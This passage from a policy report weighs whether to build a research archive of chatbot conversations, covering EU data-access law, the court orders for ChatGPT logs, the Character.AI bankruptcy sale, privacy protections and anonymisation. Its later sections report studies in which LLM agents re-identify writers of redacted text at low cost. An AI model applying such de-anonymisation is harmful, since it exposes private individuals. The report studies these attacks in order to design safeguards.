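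The best-documented refusal so far seems to have resulted more from confusion than from politics. A group of academics applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the website opened, and heard on 19 February 2026 that they had failed five of the seven conditions, according to the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). They had not shown clearly enough that they were independent of commercial interests or could keep the data secure. Two of them had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so a newcomer would probably struggle more. The independence rule could be a particular problem for chatbot research, because many academics in the field accept money or computing credits from AI companies.

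Companies object that access would reveal trade secrets. Weller said that platforms had called their data too sensitive to trust to researchers while regularly selling it to customers. A secure research environment deals with most of the legitimate concern, since researchers can see a company's hidden instructions there but can't take them away. EU law already makes a more intrusive demand of Google, requiring it to share anonymised search data with rival search engines. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* set out how in July 2026, and the rivals include chatbots that search the web. If Google can share such data with competitors, it is hard to argue that no academic could safely look at a sample of chats.

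The best-supported objection is that enforcement is weak. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, fined it €120 million two years later, partly for obstructing researchers, and accepted its plan to fix the problems only in July 2026. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, X had set restrictive entry rules, delayed its reviews and imposed tight quotas. The dispute over access concerned posts that were already public, and companies will probably fight harder over private conversations. The law firm Matheson notes that companies may have to challenge a request in Ireland within short time limits, and expects case law to develop quickly.

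The X decision settled some points that other companies would have fought over. A platform can't reject researchers because of where they work, use its terms to ban automated collection of public data, or charge high prices to keep researchers out. But a researcher who needs ChatGPT records in 2027 would be unwise to rely on Article 40 alone.

### Regulator, statistics office or archive

| | Regulator | Statistics office | Publicly funded archive |
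|---|---|---|---|
| Main strength | Can compel companies and punish them | Experienced with common definitions and compulsory surveys | Can keep detailed records for many research teams over many years |
| Main weakness | Could use the records in its own investigations | Little experience of judging conversations | Can't force companies to hand anything over |
| Political risk | High, because its job is to enforce government policy | Lower if the law protects its independence | Depends on who appoints the board and renews the budget |
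| What it should hold | Applications and audit results | Counts from shared queries | Samples of conversations, in a secure research environment |

A regulator should not hold the conversations itself, because users might reasonably fear that something they wrote would appear in a case against the company or against them. A statistics office could run the shared queries well, and it already keeps individual answers confidential by law. But it works best with questions that stay the same for years, and chatbots change every few months.

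An archive is the best of the three options for the text, provided that another body can compel companies to supply it. In September 2026 a British taskforce proposed a similar arrangement for social media, as Gardener (2026) reports in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*. Parliament would create a single independent body to vet researchers, set rules for the data and arrange secure access, and both researchers and companies would deal with it. Under Article 40, by contrast, a team comparing several services must apply separately for each.

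The taskforce did not propose this for chatbots, so Parliament would have to extend the idea to them. Even then, the body could start by arranging access to records on the companies' own systems, and copy a sample into its archive only when later teams needed to check or extend a finding. Fewer conversations would be copied, and the public would have a reason for each copy.

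## The case against building the store: courts, buyers and thieves

Even a small archive of conversations creates a new copy of them, and people tell chatbots things they tell no one else. Some products encourage such disclosures. When consumer groups tested the companion app Character.AI, a chatbot posing as a therapist promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me," according to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*.

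The founders of an archive can't control who will want it later. Between 2001 and 2006, researchers working for Boston College recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from the Northern Ireland conflict. The recordings were meant for historians, and the researchers promised to keep them sealed until the speakers died. In 2011, police in Northern Ireland investigating a 1972 murder asked the US government to help them get the tapes. An appeals court eventually cut the demand from 85 interviews to 11, but the college had to hand those over, and prosecutors used them.

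Opponents of a repository expect the same to happen to conversation records, with many more people exposed. They conclude that it is safest for nobody to keep the records.

### Courts and the ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training its models on the paper's journalism without permission. The Times and other publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, so they asked for the conversations of people who had nothing to do with the dispute.

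On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. The order covered free accounts and most paid ones, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions. A ChatGPT user asked to join the case to protect his own chats, but Wang refused and rejected his argument that the order amounted to mass surveillance. OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, though it had to keep some of what it had already saved.

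The publishers also asked to read a sample of 120 million chat logs and accepted OpenAI's counteroffer of 20 million. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), so the sample was at most about one log in a thousand. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

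Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that she found OpenAI had not explained how users' privacy was at risk. OpenAI would first remove identifying details, and a protective order limited who could see the logs and what they could do with them. She also accepted that conversations without copied journalism could be relevant to OpenAI's defence. Safety researchers want random samples for a similar reason.

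District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. He rejected both the search proposal and the privacy objection, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had cited an earlier case about wiretapped phone calls. Stein thought ChatGPT logs were different because users had submitted their words voluntarily and nobody disputed that OpenAI owned the logs, as The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* explains.

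The publishers soon demanded that OpenAI also retrieve what could be millions of deleted chats, according to Belanger (2026) in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*. In July 2026 they asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting logs and hiding its search tools, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They also alleged that OpenAI had long had an internal database of about 78 million anonymised conversations, which it used to measure copying. The court called the sample OpenAI produced unusable because it had so many redactions, according to a Ukrainian report, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026). On 2 November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on their main copyright claims, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York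 Times*.

Stein's reasoning would also apply to a repository. Its donors also submit their words voluntarily, and its lawyers would also point to de-identification and strict access rules, which a judge could treat as reasons to allow disclosure. However, the publishers would have gained little from a charity with 30,000 donors when OpenAI had billions of logs. The greater risk to a repository is someone interested in one person, such as a prosecutor or a spouse's divorce lawyer, who learns that the person donated.

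### Buyers: Character.AI and 23andMe

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its app, AI models and user accounts up for sale. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the package included private conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The package also included IP addresses and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged.

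The company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as its first bidder, at $10 million, one day after that firm was formed. It tried to keep the firm's backer secret, but the judge insisted on disclosure. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Hong found that the proposed agreement didn't require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections and didn't limit how the buyer could use or share the data. Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) reports that a draft sale contract contained none of the nine conditions on user data that state attorneys general had requested. Oregon's attorney general warned that the buyer would not have to honour deletion requests, according to Duncan's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction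 Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). By late November, 41 states and the District of Columbia had objected to the sale. The court ordered an independent privacy expert, called a consumer privacy ombudsman, to review the sale, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid worth over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it denied that this was a sale to a data buyer. It said that chat histories would move with the platform so that people could keep using their accounts, and that no accounts of users under 18 would be transferred. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, so the winning bidder did not yet have the chats.

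Leaving out minors' accounts is a big improvement on the first proposal, but it misses teenagers who gave a false age when they signed up and users who have turned 18 since they wrote their messages. The states had asked the court to protect anything a user wrote as a minor. The winning bid is about $1.50 per US account, which also pays for the brand, the app and the models. Donors to *Bowling with ChatGPT* received $5 for their conversations alone.

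The genetic-testing company 23andMe went through a similar sale in 2025, with a better result for its roughly 13 million customers. The drug company Regeneron won the original auction with a bid of $256 million, but TTAM, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, later won with $305 million. TTAM agreed to keep the existing privacy policy, including the right to delete data, and to accept limits on later sales. Still, some 1.9 million customers deleted their accounts during the bankruptcy.

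In *23andMe Holding Co* (2025), the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri set out the rules for selling personal data in bankruptcy. If a company's privacy policy forbids transferring such data, a sale must either be consistent with the policy or get the court's approval after an ombudsman's review. The policy that counts is the formal one in force on the day the company files for bankruptcy, not an earlier version or a reassuring statement elsewhere on its website. Since 2007, 23andMe's main policy had allowed it to transfer customer data in a sale of its assets.

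The judge in the 23andMe bankruptcy held that bankruptcy did not cancel state privacy laws, but those laws were easy to avoid. Five states argued that their genetic-privacy laws required each customer's express consent. 23andMe planned to move the data to a new subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary to TTAM, and the judge decided that neither step needed consent. The ombudsman had recommended asking every customer for consent, but the judge thought the parties would respond to that requirement by choosing a different legal structure with fewer protections. He also wrote that no court can ensure that data stay protected after a sale closes.

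23andMe's customers were fortunate that the highest bidder was a non-profit that wanted to run the same business under the same rules. Character.AI's users can't rely on genetic-privacy laws. *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026), an earlier Bot Mutiny report, says the federal office overseeing bankruptcies called Character.AI's privacy policy "ambiguous". Donors to a repository would need a rule that a bankruptcy court will enforce if the repository fails.

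### Thieves and insiders

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, found that anyone on the internet could open a database at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including chat messages in plain text and secret keys to DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it.

Many people also read conversations as part of their job. OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, according to a 404 Media investigation described in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). The work is codenamed Project Lily. The contractors don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates where the person lives and what they have used the chatbot for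 before. Software removes personal details first, but OpenAI acknowledges in its description of the software that it can miss unusual ones. 404 Media asked where OpenAI told users that people might read their chats, and OpenAI pointed to a help page only after the story came out.

Some chat data leaves the companies through ordinary advertising and analytics software. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2027; first appeared October 2026) audited the websites of 42 chat platforms, 25 of them general-purpose and 17 specialised in health, law or education. In May 2026 the researchers opened accounts, typed the same prompts, such as a request for a dentist in a particular neighbourhood, into each general-purpose chatbot, and recorded everything the browser sent out. They then searched that traffic for the prompts and for the titles the chatbots had given the conversations.

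The audit found that 21 platforms sent conversation titles to outside trackers and nine sent users' prompts word for word. Of the 13 general-purpose platforms that leaked titles or prompts, 11 also sent trackers the user's email address. Titles leak because trackers routinely record the title of each web page a person visits, and many chatbots put a summary of the user's question in that title. The researchers accepted every cookie request and left the privacy settings alone, so less may leak for users who refuse cookies or tighten those settings. The audit also left out mobile apps, which may behave differently.

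A repository could avoid this leak by keeping outside trackers off its donation page. Staff, researchers and software would still need access to the text, and any of them could fail as UK Biobank's approved institutions did.

### What a second copy adds

Most of this evidence concerns records that companies already hold. Refusing to build a repository would prevent only the extra harm a second copy can cause. It would not have kept OpenAI's logs out of court or Character.AI's chats out of an auction.

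Suppose, for illustration, that a company and a repository each have a 1% chance per year of a serious leak, and that the two risks are independent. Donating would then nearly double a user's yearly risk of a leak, from 1% to 1.99%. Only donors face this increase, and they have chosen to accept it. If 30,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users donated, about one user in 40,000 would take on the extra risk.

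The extra risk is larger for some donors than for others. If someone deletes their account after donating, the repository may hold the only copy of their chats, and all of their remaining risk would come from it. A donation may also combine chats from several companies with a medical survey, a combination no single company has. A thief or lawyer investigating one person would find that file more useful than anything OpenAI could supply. And if the law required companies to supply samples without asking users, as Article 40 can, the extra risk would fall on people who had not chosen it.

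The objection is strong against a large, permanent store of linked histories, but much weaker against a small sample kept for a short time, especially if the company still has the originals. People who want no records at all should focus mainly on how long companies keep them. But a company that erased every chat after a week would also erase the evidence in a case like the Raines'.

### Protections and where they fail

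**Certificates of Confidentiality** are the best American protection against court demands for research data. Research funded by the National Institutes of Health gets one automatically, and other health researchers can apply. A certificate covers sensitive information if there is even a very small risk that someone could work out whose it is. The holder must refuse to disclose the information in any federal, state or local proceeding unless the person it describes consents, and every copy is immune from legal process. Under an earlier version of this protection, the head of a New York methadone clinic refused to give police photographs of his patients in a murder case, and the state's highest court upheld his refusal in 1973.

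The certificate binds only the researchers and anyone they share the data with, so a prosecutor can still ask OpenAI for the original or search the donor's laptop for the export file. It doesn't override laws that require people to report child abuse or certain diseases. A donor in a custody dispute may feel pressured to consent to disclosure. A study of chatbots and suicide would almost certainly qualify for a certificate, but one about coding errors or fraud might not. An American certificate also can't stop a foreign court from acting against a copy in its own country.

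Federal statistical agencies have stronger protection under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act. If an agency collects data under a promise to use them only for statistics, nobody may use them to investigate or prosecute the people they describe. An employee who knowingly breaks this rule faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The law also binds outside researchers whom the agency formally appoints as its agents.

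A university or charity can't give itself this protection, because a federal agency has to collect the data or commission the collection. Congress can also weaken promises of confidentiality after people have relied on them. In 1942 it suspended the confidentiality of census records, and the following year the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. In 2001 the Patriot Act let the attorney general ask a judge for access to confidential education statistics in terrorism investigations. People who distrust the government have good reason to doubt that Congress would leave this protection in place.

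A charter that bars sale would most directly address what happened at Character.AI. The 23andMe opinion explains why this ban would work better for a charity than for a company. A bankrupt non-profit may transfer property only under the ordinary law for non-profits, which usually gives a state attorney general or a court some control over charitable assets. Creditors also can't force a non-profit into bankruptcy. The charter should require the holder, if it closes, to destroy the records or pass them to a named archive under the same terms.

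The charter binds the trustees, but they can often amend it. Donors would be safer if each consent form repeated the ban as a contract term and if any change needed an outside body's approval, though neither step would stop a court order or a theft.

**Deletion dates** limit every kind of risk because they limit how long the records exist. At the invented rate of 1% a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 3% over three years and nearly 10% over ten. A deletion date binds the holder and, by contract, the researchers, but it doesn't protect against anyone who has already taken a copy. A court can also suspend it, as Judge Wang did when she ordered OpenAI to save chats it would have erased. A holder that expects a lawsuit usually has to stop deleting relevant records even before a court orders it. The dates therefore have to be early enough that most records are gone before anyone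 asks for them.

A holder can also **split the encryption key**, so that no single organisation can open the records. In a simple version with three keyholders, the key is a secret number *K*. A computer picks another random number *a* and gives each keyholder one point on the line

*y* = *K* + *ax*

Any two points determine the line, and the line's value at *x* = 0 is the key, *K*. One point doesn't reveal the key, because a line can run through it to any possible value of *K*. Real systems do the same calculation using remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single point reveals nothing about the key. A university, a charity and an archive could each hold one point.

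Splitting the key protects against someone who steals the stored files and against a rogue employee at one of the three keyholders. It also makes deletion more reliable. If each donor's records have their own key, destroying at least two of that key's three points makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including old backups. But researchers can't analyse encrypted text in the usual way, so somebody has to unlock it, and an approved researcher can then photograph the screen. A court can also order two keyholders to cooperate. Putting one of them abroad would slow a court down, though the Boston College case shows that governments help each other get research records.

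For a repository in the United States, a certificate and a charitable charter work well together because the certificate protects against courts and the charter protects against buyers. Deleting data early and splitting the keys reduce what a thief can get. None of these measures would have prevented the UK Biobank listings, because the people responsible already had permission to use the data.

### Working without a central store

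Researchers can also leave each chat history with the user. A participant downloads an export file and a small program that runs an AI model on the participant's computer. The model reads the conversations and answers fixed questions, such as whether the user ever mentioned suicide and whether the chatbot suggested help. The participant checks the answers and sends only those, so the researchers hold no conversations that anyone could subpoena.

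The answers can still be sensitive, but the program can disguise them by tossing a virtual coin. On heads, it reports the true answer. On tails, it tosses again to choose yes or no at random. A yes from one person proves little, because the program reports yes a quarter of the time for someone without the problem. If a share *p* of participants have the problem, the expected share of yes answers is ¼ + *p*/2, so researchers can still estimate *p* for the group.

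Disguising answers with coin tosses makes rare harms very hard to measure. With 30,000 participants, the margin of error is about one percentage point, which is too large to detect a harm that affects one user in a thousand. Measuring that harm to within half its size would take more than ten million participants. Without the coin tosses, the estimate is far more precise, but the researchers have a list of who said yes.

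The other approach is to send questions to the companies' own records, as the Sentinel System does with hospitals. It covers many more people, including those who would never install a research tool. The two approaches have different gaps when set against the four safety questions from the start of this report:

| Question | Analysis on users' devices | Questions sent to company records |
|---|---|---|
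| How often does a harm occur? | Works for common harms, among people who take part | Works if someone audits the labels and the sample |
| How does a harm develop over months? | Works for patterns that researchers define in advance, even across products | Same, but for one company's product at a time |
| Did a new model version change behaviour? | Only if the export file records the version | Yes, because companies have the version and date |
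| Does a misuse detector work on real traffic? | Poorly, because users would have to label their own worst messages | Only if an outsider can read a sample |

With analysis on users' devices, as with shared queries, researchers can only answer questions that somebody has thought to ask. Moore and colleagues could have sent their categories of delusional conversation to a million devices, but they could not have written those categories without first reading the logs. Researchers would also have to read a few hundred conversations to check the model's answers.

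Participants could agree to share only those conversations, and the researchers could delete them after checking the labels. This would still create a store, but it would hold hundreds of conversations for a few months instead of millions for decades. That would not be enough to study how a new kind of harm develops, because researchers need whole histories from the people affected and may need to reread them when someone proposes a different explanation.

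## Can the text of a conversation be made anonymous?

If nobody could trace a stored conversation to its writer, most of the dangers of a second copy would disappear. A thief or a divorce lawyer would learn nothing about a particular person, and EU data protection law would not apply to the text. Companies and researchers already remove names and contact details before they analyse or publish conversations. But EU law requires more than that before text counts as anonymous, and recent experiments with AI models suggest that most personal text can't meet that standard.

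### What the law counts as anonymous

Under the GDPR, information is anonymous if it does not relate to an identified or identifiable person. Pseudonymised data have had their direct identifiers removed, but someone with further information, such as a list matching codes to names, can still identify the people they describe. The data remain personal data for anyone who has that list.

In 2025 the EU's highest court considered a case in which the recipient had no such list. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people who had commented complained that the SRB had not told them it would share their comments.

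In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an opinion always relates to its author, because it expresses that person's thinking. It also held that coded data may be anonymous to a recipient who can't identify the writers. But the Single Resolution Board (SRB) still had to tell people that Deloitte might receive their comments, because that duty depends on whether the SRB itself could identify the writers when it collected the comments. The court sent the case back to a lower court.

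Chats are full of opinions, so they relate to the people who wrote them. A repository that keeps a list linking codes to names therefore holds personal data, and has to tell donors who will receive their text. The text is personal data for the researchers who receive it only if they could identify a writer from the words alone.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published a draft test for this in July 2026. It was open for comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) set three criteria:

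- **No record isolation.** The data contain no combination of details that belongs to only one person. A record is everything in the data known to relate to the same person, so a linked history counts as a single, very large record.
- **No linkage.** Nobody can match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere, as Anthropic puts it in its own privacy rules.
- **No inference.** Nobody can use the data to reach a conclusion about an identifiable person that could affect that person and that doesn't follow from general knowledge.

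Data that meet all three are anonymous. If they fail one, the holder has to examine whether the failure would let someone identify a person. The chance of that must be insignificant, though not necessarily zero, for every person in the dataset. If it isn't, the holder must treat the whole dataset as personal data or handle the risky records separately. A contract that forbids researchers to identify people helps, but the EDPB does not treat it as equivalent to a legal ban.

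Almost any conversation longer than a few lines will fail the first criterion, because no one else will have written the same messages. Its anonymity then depends on whether someone could connect those messages to a person.

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks whether a "motivated intruder" could identify the writer. Its guidance, *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, describes this intruder as reasonably competent, with access to the internet, public records and AI chatbots, and willing to question people who know the writer. The intruder could be a journalist, a stalker or an estranged partner. A lucky guess doesn't count as identification, because the intruder needs some certainty. The ICO has had this guidance under review since a new data law passed in June 2025.

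The EU is also revising its rules. White (2026) reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that in October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

### How redaction works and what it misses

The simplest redaction software uses pattern matching, which finds text in a fixed format, such as an email address or a phone number. It is fast and predictable, but as *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) points out, it can't recognise a name it has never seen. To find names, developers train models on text in which people have marked the names. These models use the surrounding words to predict whether "Rose" is a person, as in "I told Rose", or a flower, as in "a rose bush". Presidio, a widely used tool from Microsoft, combines the two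 methods.

A language model can also read the whole conversation and rewrite phrases that reveal who the writer is. It might change "the only vet on the island" to "a vet in a rural area". The other two methods would miss the original phrase because it contains no name or number.

*REDACT* (2026) tested how often detection tools found the most sensitive personal details in multilingual text. Presidio caught 7% of them, GPT-4.1 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 77%. When a text gave only part of a detail, Presidio caught 2%. These figures depend on which details count as most sensitive, which the study had trouble labelling consistently.

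Redaction also fails on real conversations. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) rechecked tutoring transcripts that a data provider had already cleaned with Presidio, and found 201 messages that still contained identifying details, including 159 names. The software had also removed too much. More than 90% of the items it had marked as phone numbers, driving licences or course numbers had been marked wrongly. Many of the numbers it removes from a maths lesson are part of the problem the student is trying to solve.

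Nobody knows how often detection tools miss identifiers in ordinary chatbot conversations. Measuring this would require real conversations with every identifier marked. *SurrogateShield* (2026) notes that no such public collection exists, because publishing one would expose the people in it. Its own test used 1,124 invented queries. Real users make more typing errors and switch between languages, which could make their details harder to find. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) introduces a new detector but warns against relying on it alone.

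A low miss rate can still expose many people. If 10% of a million conversations contain a direct identifier and a tool cleans 95% of those, 5,000 conversations remain exposed. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ShareGPT, an open dataset of ChatGPT conversations, was withdrawn because it contained social security numbers and other personal details.

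Missing an identifier is more serious when a person's conversations are linked, because it would reveal who wrote all of them. At the same rates, someone with 200 conversations would have about 20 containing a direct identifier. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one identifier survives is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

### Why removing names is not enough

Removing every name would still leave indirect identifiers. For example, a conversation might reveal the writer's town, job and illness. If the town has 500,000 people and one in 5,000 does that job, 100 people match both details. If the illness affects one person in 100, the expected number who match all three is one.

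The expected count of one is an average, so the writer may not be the only match. The chance that none of the other 99 people with that job has the illness is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%. If the writer also mentions being left-handed, which is true of about one person in ten, the chance that nobody else matches rises to 91%. Software that searches for names and numbers would not flag any of these details.

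To identify the writer, an intruder also needs to find the same details somewhere else. Someone's job and town may be on a public profile, but an illness usually isn't. A colleague or former partner may already know about the illness, though, and could recognize the writer and learn something they had told nobody else.

Longer histories contain more such details. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 students over an academic year, with an average of 293 messages each. The Copilot users in Hicke and Tomlinson's sample, which included an unusually large share of heavy users, averaged 68 conversations over six months. A person who revealed one such detail in every 20 conversations would reveal three or four over 68 conversations.

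### From AOL's search logs to AI agents

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users for researchers. It replaced each user's name with a number, but used the same number for all of that user's searches. Within days, reporters at The New York Times had traced one number to a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, who had searched for local services and for people with her surname. AOL removed the file, but people had already copied it.

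Netflix published film ratings by 500,000 subscribers the same year, also without names. The ICO recounts that researchers identified some of these subscribers by comparing the ratings with public ones on the Internet Movie Database. They could do this by computer because ratings are numbers attached to known films. To trace ordinary text, someone still had to read it, pick out the clues and follow them up. This took so long that most people were protected.

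Language models have made it much easier to re-identify people from text. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its AI interviewer had conducted with professionals about their use of AI, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned a published work. A language model with web search found the right publication for six of them. Some of these were single-author theses, so the match identified the person interviewed. The model gave a seventh match with high confidence, but Li rejected it because the project was probably still unpublished.

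Li told Anthropic about the problem a day after the release. The company replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published and knew not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested a similar attack on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, whose names they could check because the users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. After the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, an AI agent named 226 of the users correctly and 25 wrongly. These people had not been trying to hide, so they were probably easier to find than most. The researchers also ran the agent on 33 of the Anthropic scientists. It named 11, and nine of those names seemed right, but the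 researchers had no list to confirm this.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) built a large test with known answers by having a model write 822 imaginary interviews from public facts about real people, then removing the names. The five best attackers each identified 47% to 48% of the people. All of these people had public web pages, which most chatbot users may not have, so the rate for ordinary users could be far lower.

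| Test | People correctly identified | Wrong matches | Cost or time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, scientists' interviews | 6 of 24 | 1 confident match rejected | Under $0.50, about 4 minutes |
| Lermen and colleagues, Hacker News | 226 of 338 | 25 | $1–4 |
| Lermen and colleagues, scientists' interviews | Probably 9 of 33 | 2 | $1–4 |
| Wen and Li, imaginary interviews with real people's details | 47–48% of 822, for the five best attackers | 3–11% of confident answers, for the six strongest attackers with web search | 41–258 seconds for the five best |

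The last row shows that a model's confidence is often a good guide to whether its guess is right. Wen and Li's strongest attackers were correct in 18–45% of all their guesses, but in 89–97% of those they marked as confident. An intruder could run the attack on thousands of conversations and look only at the confident answers. The remaining errors can hurt someone who never wrote the text. When the right person appeared in the search results but the model chose another answer, it named the wrong person 82% of the time.

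All these tests used forum posts or interviews, not private chats. Anthropic's interviewer asked scientists to describe a recent project, which invites identifying answers. When Wen and Li searched all 1,250 interviews, including those with people in ordinary jobs, they verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. This rate is probably a better guide to a single work-related conversation than the higher rates in the table, but it is not much of a guide to a long chat history.

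Chats, unlike interviews, can also be traced to users who publish what the chatbot wrote for them. Li cites earlier work that linked ChatGPT conversations to published articles containing the chatbot's text. A journalist who removes every personal detail from a chat can still be identified if they later publish the chatbot's draft under their byline.

### What stronger rewriting can and cannot hide

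Wen and Li also tested how well different ways of cleaning the text worked. They cleaned 143 interviews that at least one model had solved, then repeated the attack with 12 combinations of model and settings.

| Treatment | Text changed | People identified, average attacker | People identified, best attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original removal of names | 0% | 75% | 97% |
| Presidio masks remaining names and places | 0.42% | 62% | 85% |
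| Presidio, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 46% | 66% |
| A trained model removes identifying phrases | 2.64% | 35% | 56% |
| A model replaces true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34% | 57% |

Presidio, the kind of tool most dataset creators use, helped least. The trained model did better because it had learned from the attacks which phrases helped identify people, such as someone's role together with the project and its dates. But the best attacker still found more than half the people. False details protected 44 of the 143 people from every attacker. In other cases, attackers noticed that a false detail contradicted the rest of the interview, treated it as a transcription error and named the right person anyway.

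These treatments change little of the text, but Wen and Li did not measure how much research value the text loses, and they warn that the share of changed characters understates the damage. Suppose a 15-year-old asks a chatbot about dieting and the software changes the age to 25. The edit alters one character, but a researcher would judge the chatbot's answer as advice to an adult. Removing the age avoids that error, but the researcher can no longer tell that the user was a child.

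Heavy redaction can also ruin a dataset, as the court found with OpenAI's sample in the New York Times case. Holders should therefore test whether the cleaned text can still answer the research question. They could have people answer the same questions from the original and cleaned versions of a few hundred conversations, and report how often the answers change.

### Breaking the links between conversations

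A holder can also delete the codes that link one person's conversations. Then a stranger who identifies the writer of one conversation learns only what is in that conversation.

Without linked histories, Hicke and Tomlinson would have reached the wrong conclusion about Copilot. Over six months, messages on the service became more complex and users completed more tasks, which would have looked as if people were learning to use the chatbot better. The histories showed that individuals had changed very little. The complexity of a typical user's messages rose by 6–10%, while the change across the whole service was about three times as large, mainly because newer users behaved differently from earlier ones. In safety research, the same mistake could lead researchers to conclude that a chatbot was making its users feel worse when more distressed people had simply started using it.

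Someone might also restore the links between a person's chats. Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's history into an earlier and a later part, then tried to match the two using the content of the posts. Across this and two other matching tests, their method found up to 68% of the true matches with 90% of its answers correct, whereas the best older method found almost none. It did much worse at matching people across different film communities on Reddit, finding only 2.8% of the matches when 99% of its answers had to be correct. A person who discusses a divorce in one chat and tax software in another may be similarly hard to match, but someone who returns to the same problem every evening will be easier.

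A holder could link each person's conversations for a month at a time, then give that person a new code. This would let researchers study a short crisis while limiting how much is revealed if someone is identified. But it would hide slower changes like the one Adam Raine's parents describe, which took more than six months.

### Synthetic conversations

Instead of removing identifying details from real conversations, a holder can have a language model write new ones that resemble them. No person wrote the new text, so it seems to avoid the risk of identifying someone.

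Synthetic text may not be anonymous, as Wen and Li's imaginary interviews show. Human judges could not distinguish them from real interviews (they were right only 49% of the time), but AI models could still name many of the people whose details the interviews contained. Wen and Li kept those details on purpose, but a holder that generates one synthetic conversation from each real one could keep such details by accident, since a person's job, town and illness may survive in new wording. The EDPB says that synthetic data can fail its test if someone can use them to learn something new about a particular person.

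A safer method is to generate conversations from patterns shared by many people. This removes unusual cases, which are often the ones safety researchers need. The users are also simulated by a model, and the best simulator in Mehri and colleagues' study was still far from matching real users. Researchers could use such conversations to write and test their software before they get access to real ones, but they couldn't use them to discover an unknown harm or measure how often a known one occurs.

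### Controlling access instead

The last option is to leave the text mostly intact and control who can read it. This preserves the most detail, and the ICO and the EDPB agree that it can lower the risk of identification. The ICO suggests that good controls may allow a holder to share more detail while keeping the data anonymous. The EDPB is more cautious and says a holder must still examine what each person with access could do.

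A secure research environment with no internet connection would stop an AI agent from searching the web, but a model can still identify people from what it learned in training. In Wen and Li's tests, three downloadable models, the kind a repository would have to run, named between 15% and 28% of the people without searching. These people had public profiles, so the share among ordinary users may be much smaller. A researcher can also remember an unusual story and look it up at home.

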